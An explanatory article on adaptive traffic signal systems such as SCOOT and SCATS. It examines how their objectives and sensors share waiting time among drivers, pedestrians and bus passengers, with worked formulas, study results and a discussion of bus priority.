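# Whose delay counts: the objectives of adaptive traffic signals and what they teach about AI that manages shared resources

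## How does a traffic signal share out waiting time?

Traffic signals let conflicting streams of vehicles and people use the same piece of road by giving them the right of way in turn. While one stream moves, the others wait, so a signal's timings divide waiting time among everyone who arrives at the junction. Under adaptive signal control, a computer continuously changes the timings in response to measured traffic. Cities have used adaptive systems for more than forty years, and the best known are SCOOT, from Britain, and SCATS, from Australia. Engineers decide what such a system measures and what it is designed to minimise, and those decisions can favour drivers, bus passengers, pedestrians or cyclists. Much of the conflict between these groups already exists at junctions with fixed timings, where the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

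### Cycles, phases and lost time

A phase is a set of non-conflicting movements that get green together (British engineers often say "stage"). The cycle time is how long the signal takes to serve every movement once, and the split is how the green time is divided among the phases. At a crossroads of two equally busy streets, with one lane on each approach, two phases and a 60-second cycle, each street might get 24 seconds of green. The remaining 12 seconds are lost time, which consists mostly of the intervals that clear the junction between phases and the moment drivers take to get moving when the light turns green.

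The junction loses those 12 seconds in every cycle, however long the cycle is. Usable green therefore makes up 80% of a 60-second cycle and 90% of a 120-second one. The shorter cycle loses 12 minutes an hour and the longer one loses 6. According to an article in The Conversation on signals and walking, engineers whose main objective is to move cars have an understandable reason to want long cycles.

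How much the extra green matters depends on the degree of saturation, which is the traffic flow on an approach divided by the maximum flow its green time can serve. Suppose a lane can serve 1,800 vehicles an hour under a permanent green. With 24 seconds of green in every 60, it can serve 720. If 630 arrive, the degree of saturation is 0.875. In a 120-second cycle, each street gets 54 seconds of green, so the lane can serve 810 and the degree of saturation drops to 0.78. Above 1, the queue grows from cycle to cycle. Even somewhat below 1, some drivers wait through a second red because vehicles happen to arrive in bunches, and their delay climbs steeply. Delay here means the extra travel time caused by the signal, compared with passing without stopping.

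Neighbouring signals have one more setting, the offset, which is the time lag between their greens. If two signals are 400 metres apart, a group of cars travelling at 40 km/h takes 36 seconds to get from one to the other, so a 36-second offset lets it pass both without stopping. For the pattern to repeat, the two signals must share a cycle time or run on simple multiples of one. If one junction needs a long cycle, its quieter neighbours can therefore end up with the same long cycle and longer waits. Pedestrians rarely benefit from the offset, because a walker at 5 km/h takes nearly five minutes to cover the same 400 metres.

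Engineers can control these settings in three ways. Under fixed-time control, the cycle, the order of phases and their lengths follow a timetable, often with different plans for different hours. Vehicle-actuated control uses detectors, commonly wire loops under the road surface, to hold a green while vehicles keep arriving and end it early when no more come. Adaptive control recalculates splits, offsets and usually cycle times, often across a whole network. Computers first ran urban signals in the early 1960s, according to a 1981 report on SCOOT by TRL, the British transport research laboratory. Surveys later in that decade found that savings in people's time and vehicle running costs would probably cover the cost of the equipment within a year. Those computers often used timetables based on old traffic data. Adaptive control avoids this problem by measuring traffic as it arrives.

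### The pedestrian's wait

For someone on foot the cycle time matters in a different way. Let the cycle last C seconds and the walk signal g seconds, and let a pedestrian arrive at a random moment and obey the signal. With probability g/C the walk signal is showing and there is no wait. With probability (C − g)/C it is not, and the wait is equally likely to be anything from zero up to C − g, so it averages (C − g)/2. Multiplying the last two terms gives the average over all arrivals:

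average wait = (C − g)² / 2C

With a 6-second walk signal, pedestrians wait an average of about 24 seconds in a 60-second cycle and 54 seconds in a 120-second one. The longer cycle gives drivers more usable green time but more than doubles the average wait for pedestrians. Lengthening the walk signal to 30 seconds in the 120-second cycle reduces that wait to 34 seconds.

The formula comes from the *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard American reference on traffic performance. The National Academies' *Guide to Pedestrian Analysis* (2022) reports that it predicts delay accurately for people who arrive at random and cross in one stage. It fails for the second half of a crossing with a stop on a central island, because pedestrians reach the island in a group at a time set by the first signal. They may then have no further wait or wait for most of a cycle. *Validation of HCM Pedestrian Delay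 Model for Interrupted Facilities* (2005) warns that upstream signals can also make arrivals non-random on streets with coordinated signals. The derivation also assumes a walk signal in every cycle and a constant cycle length. The 2010 edition of the manual sets g four seconds longer than the displayed time, which would lower the two averages above to about 21 and 50 seconds.

### The cycle that suits drivers

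Drivers do not want the longest possible cycle either. A University of Idaho teaching page describes the trade-off: very short cycles waste too much of the hour in changes of phase, while very long ones keep vehicles waiting for their turn. The usual answer is a formula that the British researcher F. V. Webster published in 1958 for the cycle that minimises average vehicle delay at an isolated fixed-time junction:

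C = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y)

Here L is the lost time per cycle in seconds. To find Y, an engineer takes the busiest lane in each phase, divides its flow by the flow it could discharge if the light were always green, and adds up the results. At the crossroads above, each phase contributes 630/1,800, or 0.35, so Y is 0.7. With L at 12, the best cycle is 23/0.3, or about 77 seconds. If traffic grows to 720 vehicles an hour in each lane, Y rises to 0.8 and the best cycle to 115 seconds. The longer cycle raises the average pedestrian's wait from about 33 seconds to 52.

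Webster also gave a formula for delay, which for this crossroads yields roughly 28 seconds per vehicle at the 77-second optimum, 31 at 60 seconds and 32 at 120. Shortening the cycle from 77 seconds to 60 would add about three seconds to each driver's delay and cut each pedestrian's by about eight. Lengthening it from 77 to 120 would increase delay for both groups. So the interests of drivers and pedestrians conflict only below the drivers' optimum, and a city whose cycles are longer than that can help both groups by shortening them. Something like this seems to have happened in Perth, Western Australia, where the city centre adopted a 120-second maximum and, where possible, two walk signals per cycle. Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Options for reducing pedestrian delays at traffic signals* (2021) reports that total travel time there fell by 5% in the peaks and pedestrian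 delay by 10 to 11%.

Webster's formula has no term for pedestrians, so by default it gives their delay no weight against that of people in vehicles. It counts a bus with fifty passengers as a vehicle, regardless of how many people are aboard, and it leaves out neighbouring signals. As Y approaches 1, the cycle length it gives grows without limit, so an engineer has to impose a maximum at overloaded junctions.

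### Push buttons, automatic walk signals and crossing times

The time people need to cross can also override the optimum. In the United States, the walk signal generally lasts at least 4 to 7 seconds. A clearance interval follows, long enough for someone who stepped off at the last moment to reach the other side at 3.5 feet (1.07 metres) per second. A 60-foot road therefore needs about 17 seconds of clearance, or 24 seconds in total with a 7-second walk signal. The assumed speed is too fast for some people. Kittelson, a transport consultancy, cites research in which about 8% of adults aged 60 and under, and 26% of those over 60, walked more slowly.

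Cars waiting on a quiet side street need much less green time than pedestrians crossing the main road. Without push buttons or pedestrian signals, the side street's minimum green must be long enough for a pedestrian to cross. The engineering text *Local Controller Parameters* explains that with them, the minimum can be as short as 5 to 10 seconds, and the controller adds crossing time only after somebody presses the button. Engineers argue for buttons because an automatic walk signal, shown every cycle, delays traffic on the main road even when nobody is crossing.

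The button shifts this delay to people on foot. If pedestrians must press it before the phase begins, someone alone who arrives a second late waits almost a full cycle, even if parallel traffic is moving on green the whole time. The average wait for a lone pedestrian is half the cycle (C/2), or 60 seconds in a 120-second cycle, compared with 54 seconds if a 6-second walk signal comes on automatically. The gap is much larger where the automatic signal stays on for most of the parallel green. Queensland's Department of Transport and Main Roads nevertheless recommends automatic operation only where there are many pedestrians and the cycle is long enough to fit every phase.

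At Portland's "half signals", the main road stays green until a pedestrian presses a button, and the wait could reach about 70 seconds. Bussey's *Reducing Pedestrian Delay at Half Signals in the City of Portland, OR* describes how the city reviewed 25 of its 47 half signals and cut the maximum wait by a quarter overall. It did this partly by shortening the minimum time the main road stays green before the signal can respond to a button. Engineers had often set that minimum high in case a button jammed and called the walk signal repeatedly. This protected drivers from an occasional fault, but it could lengthen the wait for every pedestrian who pressed a working button.

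### Do long waits make people cross against the signal?

The best evidence comes from an experiment at two mid-block crossings in Miami-Dade County, because the researchers changed the wait themselves. They set the main road's minimum green to 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes and watched what people did. The results for the first crossing, on Alton Road, appear in the Florida Department of Transportation's *Miami-Dade Pedestrian Safety Project*:

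| Minimum green for vehicles | 30 s | 1 min | 2 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pedestrian delay | 15 s | 37 s | 47 s |
| Average vehicle delay | 15 s | 7.5 s | 5 s |
| Pedestrians who pressed the button and waited for the walk signal | 98% | 85% | 64% |
| Cycles with a pedestrian trapped mid-road | 0% | 19% | 23% |

At the second crossing, on a one-way road with less traffic, the share who waited fell from 82% to 65% and then 61%. The share fell at both crossings, though two is a small sample. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Phase II Conclusions* on the project attributes violations to a combination of wait time and perceived risk.

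Larger observational studies are harder to interpret. Miladi, Waygood and colleagues (2025), in *Distractions or long waits?*, recorded 4,711 pedestrians at 24 junctions in Montreal and Quebec City. Where waits were under 30 seconds, the odds of starting on red were 3.8 times lower. In Montreal, where most walk signals are automatic, 8% of pedestrians started on red, compared with 29% in Quebec City, where most signals need a button. The buttons may not explain the whole difference, because Quebec City also stops all traffic for a separate pedestrian phase at the end of the cycle, and people who obeyed the signal there waited longer (45 seconds on average against 33).

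*Pedestrian Traffic Signal Violations* (Singleton, Mekker and Boyer, 2023) found that 22% of 5,589 crossings in Utah began on a steady "don't walk", and that the violators had waited *less* than other people. This is consistent with the Miami result, because people who cross on red cut their own waits short, which makes individual waiting times a poor guide to the effect of a long red. University of Queensland research, cited in the Queensland guideline, is harder to reconcile with Miami because it found compliance highest at delays of 60 to 90 seconds. But it also found that people obey more on wide roads and in heavy traffic, where long waits are also common, and this may explain the higher compliance. On balance, the Miami result looks sound. Long waits push people to cross on red, although fear of the traffic holds some of them back.

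In the late 1990s, FHWA's *Capacity Analysis of Pedestrian and Bicycle Facilities* had already proposed building this into official grades for crossings. A crossing gets an A if the average wait is under 10 seconds and an F if it is over 60, and the likelihood of violations rises from low to very high as the grade worsens. The 24-second wait calculated above would get a C and the 54-second wait an E.

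### Where the value choices enter

A judgement about whose time matters can shape four choices about a signal system: what it senses, what it optimises, what it treats as a constraint, and what its owners measure afterwards.

Sensing is the least visible way a signal shares out waiting time. A loop in the road registers vehicle after vehicle and can extend their green light. In STREAMS, the control system common in Queensland, a push button registers at most one press per cycle, so fifty waiting people register the same as one. Counting only one press is no longer a hard technical limit, because researchers can now use LiDAR, a laser-based sensor, to track individual pedestrians and how long they wait, as in *Vehicle and Pedestrian Traffic Signal Performance Measures Using LiDAR-Derived Trajectory Data*.

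A signal controller's objective is the quantity it minimises or maximises. Average vehicle delay is one option. FHWA guidance on congested junctions lists others, including throughput, fuel consumption, and the size and location of queues, and notes that some timing methods don't state their objective. Objectives can also change with the time of day. Queensland's signal policy is to maximise throughput on the main roads in peak periods, minimise stops there at other busy times, and reduce delay for all road users only when traffic is light.

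A constraint is a limit that the controller must respect whatever the effect on its objective. For pedestrians, the usual example is a minimum crossing time, which protects people already on the road. A signal can meet this minimum and still keep people waiting at the kerb for two minutes. A maximum cycle time limits that wait if the walk signal appears in every cycle.

Kittelson points out that the software American engineers typically use to time signals does not calculate pedestrian delay, and that a junction can have an average vehicle delay of 20 seconds while pedestrians wait 80. An engineer can therefore report a successful retiming without calculating how long pedestrians wait. When cities do have a strategy for pedestrians, it is generally about safety, according to Sirisha Kothuri of Portland State University, quoted in NITC's *Pedestrian signal timing can be improved through control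 strategies at intersections*.

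## Whose delay did SCOOT and SCATS count?

SCOOT's designers set out to reduce vehicle delay. SCATS works from how fully vehicles use each green light and does not measure delay. Neither system's original calculations included pedestrians or distinguished a full bus from an empty one. Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026) report in *FairSCOSCA* that the two systems control more than 60,000 junctions, and argue that fairness has been largely absent from the design of both.

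### Origins

Both projects began as responses to congestion. In Sydney, the New South Wales Department of Main Roads developed SCATS in the early 1970s. The department had recruited the system's technical leader, Arthur Sims, from IBM after he worked on an early set of coordinated signals in the inner city, according to *Learning from Corporate Memory or Using Myths to Support the Current Ideology*, a history from the Australian institute for traffic planners (AITPM). In *The Sydney coordinated adaptive traffic (SCAT) system philosophy and benefits*, Sims and Dobinson (1980) write that Sydney's congestion kept growing despite heavy spending on roads and public transport, and they present SCATS as a cheap way to improve movement on arterial roads. Sims also expected fewer accidents, less fuel use and air pollution, and more pleasant residential streets, but the paper's abstract does not mention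 pedestrians.

In Britain, TRL (then the Transport and Road Research Laboratory) began work on SCOOT in 1973 with the signal equipment makers Ferranti, GEC and Plessey. *SCOOT* (Hunt, Robertson and colleagues, 1981) explains that good fixed-time plans took one or two weeks of staff time per junction to prepare, so towns often ran old ones, and that partly responsive systems had not consistently done better. The team wanted SCOOT to outperform up-to-date fixed-time plans without anyone having to calculate plans in advance.

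SCOOT's structure comes from TRANSYT, TRL's program for calculating fixed-time plans. TRANSYT tests small timing changes on a traffic model and keeps those that improve a score called the performance index. SCOOT does the same continuously, using live data and an index of the same name.

### How SCOOT turns vehicles into a score

SCOOT's detectors are wire loops at the upstream end of each street, ideally just past the previous set of signals. The computer uses their data to build a histogram of how traffic flow varies over the cycle. It then predicts when each vehicle will reach the stop line, using an average travel time that an engineer has entered. It adds vehicles due during red to a modelled queue, which empties during green at a fixed rate that an engineer has also entered.

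Suppose a vehicle arrives every 6 seconds at a signal that is red for 36 seconds of a 60-second cycle. Six vehicles are waiting when the light changes. The queue then discharges one vehicle every 2 seconds while others keep arriving, so it clears in 18 seconds. Averaged over the cycle, the queue is 2.7 vehicles long. The average queue also measures delay, because it equals the vehicle-hours of waiting in each hour, here 2.7, or about 16 seconds per vehicle.

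The performance index (PI) is the sum of these average queues over all the approaches, with two optional additions:

PI = Σ (Q + aS + bK)

Here Q is the average queue on an approach, S is the number of vehicles that stop, and K is the share of the cycle during which a stationary queue covers the detector. Engineers choose the weights a and b. K is included because a queue that reaches the detector may soon block the junction behind it.

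The weight on stops is itself a small value judgement. According to Hunt and colleagues, timings that treat one stop as equal to about 20 seconds of delay come close to minimising fuel consumption but cause slightly more delay. The team used a much lower weight in the Glasgow and Coventry trials because it mainly wanted to shorten journeys.

The index has no term for pedestrians. Two cars waiting 30 seconds at a red light add 60 vehicle-seconds of delay, but forty people waiting a minute at the kerb add nothing.

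### What the three optimisers minimise

SCOOT adjusts splits, offsets and cycle times separately, and only one of these adjustments depends mainly on the index.

A few seconds before each change of phase, the split optimiser compares changing early, on schedule or late. It picks the option with the lowest maximum degree of saturation on the junction's approaches, subject to minimum green times. If one approach is at 95% and the others are at 70%, the crowded one gains a few seconds of green. Most of that change lasts one cycle, to absorb random bunching, but the computer stores a smaller part so that the split can follow longer trends. In a network of 50 junctions, the optimiser makes roughly 6,000 decisions an hour, about two-thirds of which leave the timings unchanged.

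The offset optimiser works once per cycle at each junction. It considers moving all the junction's phases a few seconds earlier or later and chooses the timing that gives the lowest index, summed over the streets that link the junction to neighbouring signals. When queues threaten to block a junction, the optimiser favours short streets over longer ones with room to store vehicles.

The cycle optimiser adjusts the cycle time shared by a group of junctions. At intervals of at least two and a half minutes, it can lengthen or shorten the cycle by a few seconds to keep the busiest junction at about 90% saturation. Quieter junctions can run two cycles in the time of one, which engineers call double-cycling. The optimiser also takes vehicle delay into account, as it may lengthen the shared cycle if double-cycling would then reduce overall delay. In an example from Hunt and colleagues, raising the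 shared cycle from 64 seconds to 80 allows two-thirds of the junctions to run 40-second cycles.

A British government Traffic Advisory Leaflet, *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999), gives the impression that all three optimisers work from the index. According to the more specific 1981 report, SCOOT sets the cycle time mainly by vehicle saturation. Adding pedestrian delay to the index would therefore have done little for pedestrians unless the designers had also changed the rule for setting the cycle time.

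### Pedestrians as a constraint

The 1981 design accounts for pedestrians through limits on the optimisers. Crossing times help to determine minimum greens and the shortest permitted cycle, typically 30 or 40 seconds. These limits don't shorten the wait for people still at the kerb, and a higher minimum cycle can lengthen it. Engineers chose the longest permitted cycle, typically 90 to 120 seconds, to give traffic the most capacity without making red times unduly long.

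Thirty years later, two TRL managers, Jackman and Hutt (2011), wrote that pedestrians "have not been considered at all in the calculations". Their paper, *Provision for all*, introduced new pedestrian features for SCOOT. Until then, SCOOT had run the pedestrian phase at whatever point in the cycle delayed vehicles least, and engineers who wanted to help pedestrians mostly had to do it by limiting the cycle time.

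It is easy to trace how rising traffic lengthens their wait. Take the crossroads from the previous section, with two equally busy streets, 12 seconds of lost time (L) and lanes that can each discharge 1,800 vehicles an hour. If the two phases share the green equally, the degree of saturation is YC / (C − L), where Y is again the sum of flow over discharge rate for the two phases. Setting this to 0.9 gives the cycle that the optimiser moves towards:

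C = 0.9L / (0.9 − Y)

| Vehicles per hour in each lane | 630 | 675 | 720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle that gives 90% saturation | 54 s | 72 s | 108 s |
| Average pedestrian wait with a 6-second walk signal in every cycle | 21 s | 30 s | 48 s |

With 14% more traffic, the cycle doubles and the pedestrian's wait more than doubles, although the number of pedestrians is the same. At about 730 vehicles an hour, the cycle reaches 120 seconds. If that is the maximum, the average pedestrian's wait stops growing at 54 seconds, and further traffic lengthens the vehicle queues instead.

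Engineers can change the 90% target. With 720 vehicles an hour, raising it to 95% would cut the cycle from 108 seconds to 76 and the pedestrian's wait from 48 seconds to 32. But by Webster's delay formula, it would also raise drivers' average delay from about 42 seconds to 60. So the designers had a good reason to avoid very high saturation, but their rule includes only the effect on drivers, not the pedestrian's wait.

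The same rule helps pedestrians when traffic is light. If every approach is below 90%, SCOOT shortens the cycle step by step, whereas an old fixed-time plan might keep a long cycle running all afternoon. Hunt and colleagues also note that double-cycling is particularly valuable at pedestrian crossings. At one junction in Coventry, though, engineers went back to double-cycling to recover lost traffic capacity. SCOOT had been running the junction on a single long cycle, and the crossing phase held up an important stream of vehicles each time a pedestrian pressed the button. The change probably shortened the wait for pedestrians too, but the survey timed only vehicles.

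### How SCATS measures the use of green

SCATS places its loops at the stop line, where they register vehicles leaving the queue. Barry McCann, in *A Review of SCATS Operation and Deployment in Dublin*, a paper from the city council's traffic department, gives its formula for the degree of saturation:

DS = [g − (T − nt)] / g

The green lasts g seconds, n vehicles cross the loop, and no vehicle is over the loop for T seconds of the green. There are gaps between vehicles even when a lane is flowing as well as it can, and t is the average gap in that case. SCATS calculates t from the highest flow it has recorded in the lane. The vehicles therefore needed nt seconds of empty time, and the remaining T − nt seconds were wasted.

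If the green lasts 40 seconds, t is 1 second, and 12 vehicles pass while the loop is clear for a total of 28 seconds, the vehicles needed 12 of those clear seconds and the other 16 were wasted. That leaves 24 of the 40 seconds used, a degree of saturation of 60%. If 18 vehicles pass and the loop is clear for 22 seconds, only 4 seconds are wasted and the degree of saturation is 90%. The degree of saturation can exceed 100% when vehicles move slowly over the loop with less clear time between them than t.

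This measure does not include delay, even for drivers. *The Evolution of Urban Traffic Control* (Hamilton, Waterson and colleagues, 2013) points out that detectors at the stop line give SCATS no information about queue length. A fully used green might have left either three or thirty vehicles waiting.

SCATS sets the split to balance saturation between approaches, which its engineers call "EQUISAT". In McCann's example, phase A has 56% of the cycle and is 82% saturated, while phase B has 44% and is 70% saturated. Moving three percentage points of the cycle from B to A would change saturation to about 78% for A and 75% for B. SCATS compares several such shifts and adopts the one that gives the lowest saturation in the busiest lane.

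Equal saturation can produce very unequal waits. For example, a main road might carry 1,080 vehicles an hour in a lane and a side road 180, on a 120-second cycle with 12 seconds of lost time. Equalising saturation gives the main road about 93 seconds of green and the side road 15. Both are then 78% saturated, but if vehicles arrive evenly, the average delay is about 8 seconds on the main road and 51 on the side road. Riehl and colleagues similarly complain that both systems systematically penalise side roads with few vehicles. They propose adding accumulated waiting time to the calculation, though again only for vehicles.

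### The settings behind the SCATS cycle

SCATS also bases the cycle time on saturation, but it uses settings that engineers choose for each group of junctions. In Dublin the minimum cycle is usually 40 seconds and the maximum 120. McCann describes one group where the engineers specified a 100-second cycle at 88% saturation and a 120-second cycle at 96%. SCATS interpolates between these points, so 90% saturation gives a 105-second cycle.

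Dublin generally lets only main-road approaches trigger a longer cycle. Each junction also has a "stretch" phase, normally the main road's, which receives all the extra time once the cycle passes a chosen length. In the group just described, that length was 100 seconds, so when the cycle grew to 120 seconds, the main road got all 20 extra seconds. People waiting to cross the main road got 20 more seconds of red and no more time to walk.

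The stretch phase has other advantages. It cannot be skipped or cut short, and it collects any time the other phases leave unused, according to *Traffic Signals in Microsimulation Modelling* (2018), guidance from Roads and Maritime Services, the New South Wales agency that then ran SCATS. The other phases run only when a vehicle or a push button calls them. For models of new signals, the agency recommended a nominal cycle of 140 seconds and a minimum pedestrian green of 6 seconds, unless it specified otherwise. It allowed shorter cycles off-peak and on minor routes, and longer walk signals where safety required them, and it has since replaced the document. But a signal that ran at those defaults would keep pedestrians waiting an average of 64 seconds, an F on the scale in FHWA's 1990s proposal, even if the walk signal appeared in every cycle.

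Engineers can also multiply an approach's measured saturation by a "calibration factor". At 80, SCATS treats the approach as if it were only 80% as saturated as it is, and above 100 it treats the approach as more saturated than it is. An engineer can use the factor to favour one group of drivers over another, but not to favour pedestrians directly, because SCATS has no saturation figure for pedestrians.

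### A full bus and a nearly empty car

Both systems give a bus slightly more weight than a car because it is longer, regardless of how many people either carries. In the SCATS example above, each car covers the loop for 1 second and needs a 1-second gap, so it accounts for 2 seconds of green. A bus that covers the loop for 2 seconds and needs the same gap accounts for 3 seconds, as much as one and a half cars. SCOOT's counting unit similarly combines the flow of vehicles with the time they spend over the detector.

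If the bus carries fifty people and each car only its driver, a bus passenger's time counts for 3% as much as a driver's (1.5 divided by 50). This is an implicit weight, a relative value that follows from how the system behaves, whether or not anyone chose it. It can reverse a decision. Suppose a change of offset would delay the bus by 20 seconds and save four drivers 10 seconds each. SCOOT would calculate that the change adds 30 vehicle-seconds of delay and removes 40, so it would make the change. Person delay is the total time that people, instead of vehicles, spend waiting. By that measure, the change adds 1,000 seconds and removes 40.

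Hunt and colleagues called buses a particularly important part of the traffic and expected them to benefit as congestion fell. That argument is reasonable where buses share the road with other traffic, since a shorter queue helps every vehicle in it. It is weaker where a bus route crosses a busier road, because the bus then competes with the larger flow for green time. The 1981 report left priority for individual buses to later versions of SCOOT.

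### What the sensors imposed and what people chose

The strongest defence of the designers is that they worked with the information they had. A wire loop can detect a vehicle but can't count the people inside it or those standing at the kerb. TRL has described signal control strategies, including SCOOT, as designed around such loops to make the best use of the data they can provide. Hamilton and colleagues argue more broadly that the available technology has defined the leading control systems in every period. Push buttons added little information because SCATS, like Queensland's STREAMS, logs a demand only as on or off and doesn't count presses, as Main Roads WA's *Signal Data Information for Modelling* shows. The engineers also had a clear brief to relieve congestion, and SCOOT did this well. Its trials suggested about 12% less vehicle delay than under good fixed-time plans.

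This explains why neither system could respond to a crowd at the kerb as it formed, but not why the objective left pedestrians out. SCOOT already depended on travel times and discharge rates that engineers measured on the street and typed in. They could have entered typical pedestrian numbers in the same way and calculated the average wait. Such estimates would have been crude, but usually closer to the truth than counting pedestrian delay as zero. The test area in Glasgow, which the team fitted with 120 vehicle detectors, had plenty of pedestrians, with busy shopping streets and pedestrian phases at 29 junctions.

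SCOOT's treatment of buses was even more clearly a decision about priorities that the loops had not forced on its designers. By 1975 TRL had published BUS TRANSYT, a way to calculate fixed-time plans that took account of how buses typically move. SCOOT's designers cited it but still released a first version that treated buses as ordinary traffic. Postponing separate treatment of buses may have been sensible, given how hard it had been to make any responsive system work.

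Hunt and colleagues knew that people choose the objective, because they wrote that TRANSYT could minimise delay, stops, fuel consumption or any other objective its users selected. Yet they gave no reason in their report for leaving pedestrian delay out of SCOOT's index. Most likely, nobody decided this separately, and the index came over from TRANSYT with the rest of the method.

Other choices belonged to the cities that installed the systems. They could set the maximum cycle, the saturation target, the approaches that may lengthen the cycle and the phase that collects spare time, all of which affect how long pedestrians wait. WalkSydney's *Some problems with Sydney traffic signals*, written by a campaigner for walking, complains that SCATS cannot count pedestrians but puts part of the blame on the road agency's signal design rules. The agency's successor now seems to accept some of this.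 Ballm's *The Evolution of Traffic Signal Operations*, a presentation by the official in charge of signal programming across New South Wales, lists shorter cycles, double-cycling and automatic walk signals among the options for giving pedestrians priority. SCATS can already do all three without a detector that counts people, though Ballm acknowledges that they can reduce green time for vehicles and delay drivers.

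## How were buses, pedestrians and cyclists added to these systems?

SCOOT's developers added priority for individual buses in 1996, fifteen years after the system's first full report. They added a feature for pedestrians in 2010, and in 2015 London began trials that gave SCOOT data on cyclists. Better detectors made much of this possible, but engineers still had to decide how much each group could delay other traffic.

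### Holding a green for a bus

Engineers can favour buses without detecting them by giving a road with many buses more weight when SCOOT sets splits and offsets. Gibson calls this passive priority in *Quantifying the Benefits of New Bus Priority Logic in SCOOT*. Every car on the road gets the same help as the buses, which limits how much engineers can favour buses this way. Active priority instead responds to individual buses.

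Bus priority in SCOOT begins when a bus passes a detection point, normally 10 to 15 seconds from the stop line. In London this point is only a set of coordinates, because the iBus system tracks buses by GPS. SCOOT places the bus in its modelled queue, behind any cars already waiting, and predicts when it will cross the stop line. If the light is green but due to change before the bus crosses, SCOOT can extend the green, up to a maximum that engineers choose. If the light is red, SCOOT can shorten the phases before the bus's green so that it comes early, which engineers call a recall. It can also skip a phase for one cycle, but British engineers rarely allow this, because people who know the usual order may expect a green that doesn't come. Jackman and Hutt advise against skipping a pedestrian phase unless it runs more than once per cycle. After the bus has gone, SCOOT brings the timings back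 to its normal optimisation.

SCOOT gives a bus priority only if the other approaches have enough spare capacity. Suppose a bus is 10 seconds from the stop line and the green has 4 seconds left. The bus needs a 6-second extension, plus perhaps 2 more seconds in case it is slow. At a crossroads with a 60-second cycle and 24 seconds of green for each street, those 8 seconds come out of the side street's green if the cycle length stays the same. With 360 vehicles an hour in each side-street lane, the degree of saturation there rises from 50% to 75% for one cycle, and SCOOT extends the green. With 630 vehicles an hour, it would rise from 88% to 131%. If engineers have set the saturation limit at 100%, SCOOT does not extend the green.

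Engineers choose separate limits for extensions and recalls. The extension limit may allow some oversaturation, but the recall limit is normally set to prevent it because recalls disrupt other traffic much more.

These limits do not depend on how many people are on the bus. In the example, a bus that misses the green waits about 30 seconds, which is 1,500 seconds of person delay if it carries fifty passengers. The extension would add roughly 560 vehicle-seconds of delay on the side street's two approaches before the queues cleared, assuming that cars arrive evenly. Refusing the extension would therefore increase person delay unless the average car held nearly three people. The result could differ if several buses requested priority in quick succession, because the side street's queues would have no time to clear.

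### What buses gained in London

In extensive trials in London, priority typically saved each bus about 4 seconds per junction. Jackman and Hutt report that it cut bus delay by as much as 50% where saturation was low, but by only 5 to 10% where it was high. Disruption to other traffic was insignificant at low saturation but could be large at high saturation. Priority therefore works best at quiet times and helps buses least in the peaks, when roads are congested and buses tend to be full.

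*An Evaluation of Transit Signal Priority and SCOOT Adaptive Signal Control* (Zhang, 2001) found a similar pattern in simulations of 21 junctions in Arlington, Virginia. Off-peak, priority helped buses without apparent harm to other traffic. In the peak, it helped buses but harmed other traffic, and the overall effect was usually negative because cars greatly outnumbered buses.

Relaxing the limits doesn't always help buses, because they often share the road with the traffic that priority delays. Skipping a phase saves a bus about 4 seconds on average if the skipped road is fairly quiet, but the saving can fall to 1 second if that road is busy, because growing queues hold up other buses. Gibson simulated priority on several approaches to a junction near Balls Pond Road in London, with extensions of up to 30 seconds and a saturation limit of 130%. Other traffic was badly delayed, and buses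 gained little or nothing extra.

Giving priority only to late buses uses the available time more carefully. A bus management system checks each bus against its timetable, or checks its gap to the bus in front, and sends SCOOT a priority level from 0 to 6. In TRL's simulations of frequent services, giving every bus priority cut average journey times the most but did not make the gaps between buses more even. Giving priority only to late buses cut passengers' waits at stops the most and delayed other vehicles less.

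Uneven gaps between buses lengthen the average wait because more passengers arrive during the long gaps. If buses come at alternating gaps of 4 and 16 minutes, someone who turns up at random waits 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 5 minutes if the gap is always 10. A signal that holds a green for a late bus can therefore save time for people who haven't boarded yet. Measures of delay to vehicles or to passengers already on the bus leave out that benefit. By 2018 London was using late-bus priority, and Lakache and Smart (2018), in *Saving time for bus passengers, pedestrians and cyclists in London*, put its benefit at 2 to 5 seconds per bus at each junction.

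In Sydney, separate software similarly ranks requests from buses before passing them to SCATS. Ballm lists passenger loads among the information the software can use, so a full bus can outrank an empty one. Sydney's trams get full priority at almost every location.

### When priority delays the vehicle it is meant to help

A signal controller has to set its timings before the bus arrives. If there is a stop just before the junction, the bus may spend ten seconds or forty there, and nobody knows which in advance. SCOOT's engineers originally dealt with this by detecting buses only after they had left the stop, which was often too late to extend the green.

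In the presentation *Transit Signal Priority*, Donaldson, who designs such systems, shows the danger of starting earlier with a hypothetical Toronto streetcar. The green is about to end, and the system estimates that the streetcar will arrive in 26 seconds. Toronto allows extensions of up to 30 seconds, so the signal stays green. But the streetcar is late, the extension runs out, and the light turns red just before the streetcar arrives.

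Suppose the other phases take 40 seconds. The 30-second extension then delays the start of the streetcar's next green from 40 to 70 seconds after the normal end of the last one. A streetcar that arrives 35 seconds after that normal end misses the extended green and waits 35 seconds instead of 5. Everyone on the cross street also waits an extra 30 seconds, without helping the streetcar.

A shorter maximum extension limits the damage but also rules out some extensions that would have worked. Montreal allows up to 5 seconds and Rotterdam up to 20. Donaldson prefers to make arrivals more predictable by removing stops just before junctions.

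TRL instead kept the stops and added a second detector to cancel the extension once the bus had passed. In Gibson's Balls Pond Road simulation, priority on a single approach with the original type of detector cut average bus delay from 52.9 seconds to 46.6. Detecting buses before the stop and cancelling unneeded green cut it to 42.3 with the best settings, while delay to other vehicles across the network rose from 74.3 seconds to 76.3. But a cancel detector only saves time when the bus gets through before the maximum extension expires.

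Pedestrian crossing times can also limit priority. At Spadina Avenue and Nassau Street in Toronto, the side street's green is already the minimum that pedestrians need to cross, so the signal cannot shorten it for a streetcar. Dutch engineers often divide such a crossing into short sections with separate signals, which lets them clear the tracks in 10 seconds. Pedestrians can still cross in one go when no late tram is coming, but when one is, some may have to wait on an island so that tram passengers lose less time.

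Donaldson also recommends giving extra green afterwards to the movement that lost time. Toronto's equipment can already do this, but the city rarely uses the feature.

### Longer walk signals for crowds

SCOOT's pedestrian feature was meant to let more people start crossing when a crowd had gathered. Engineers could define up to four priority levels, each with extra seconds for the walk signal and a higher saturation target for vehicles. Without the higher target, the feature could have made pedestrians wait longer, because more walking time leaves less green for vehicles and SCOOT would normally lengthen the cycle to bring saturation back to 90%.

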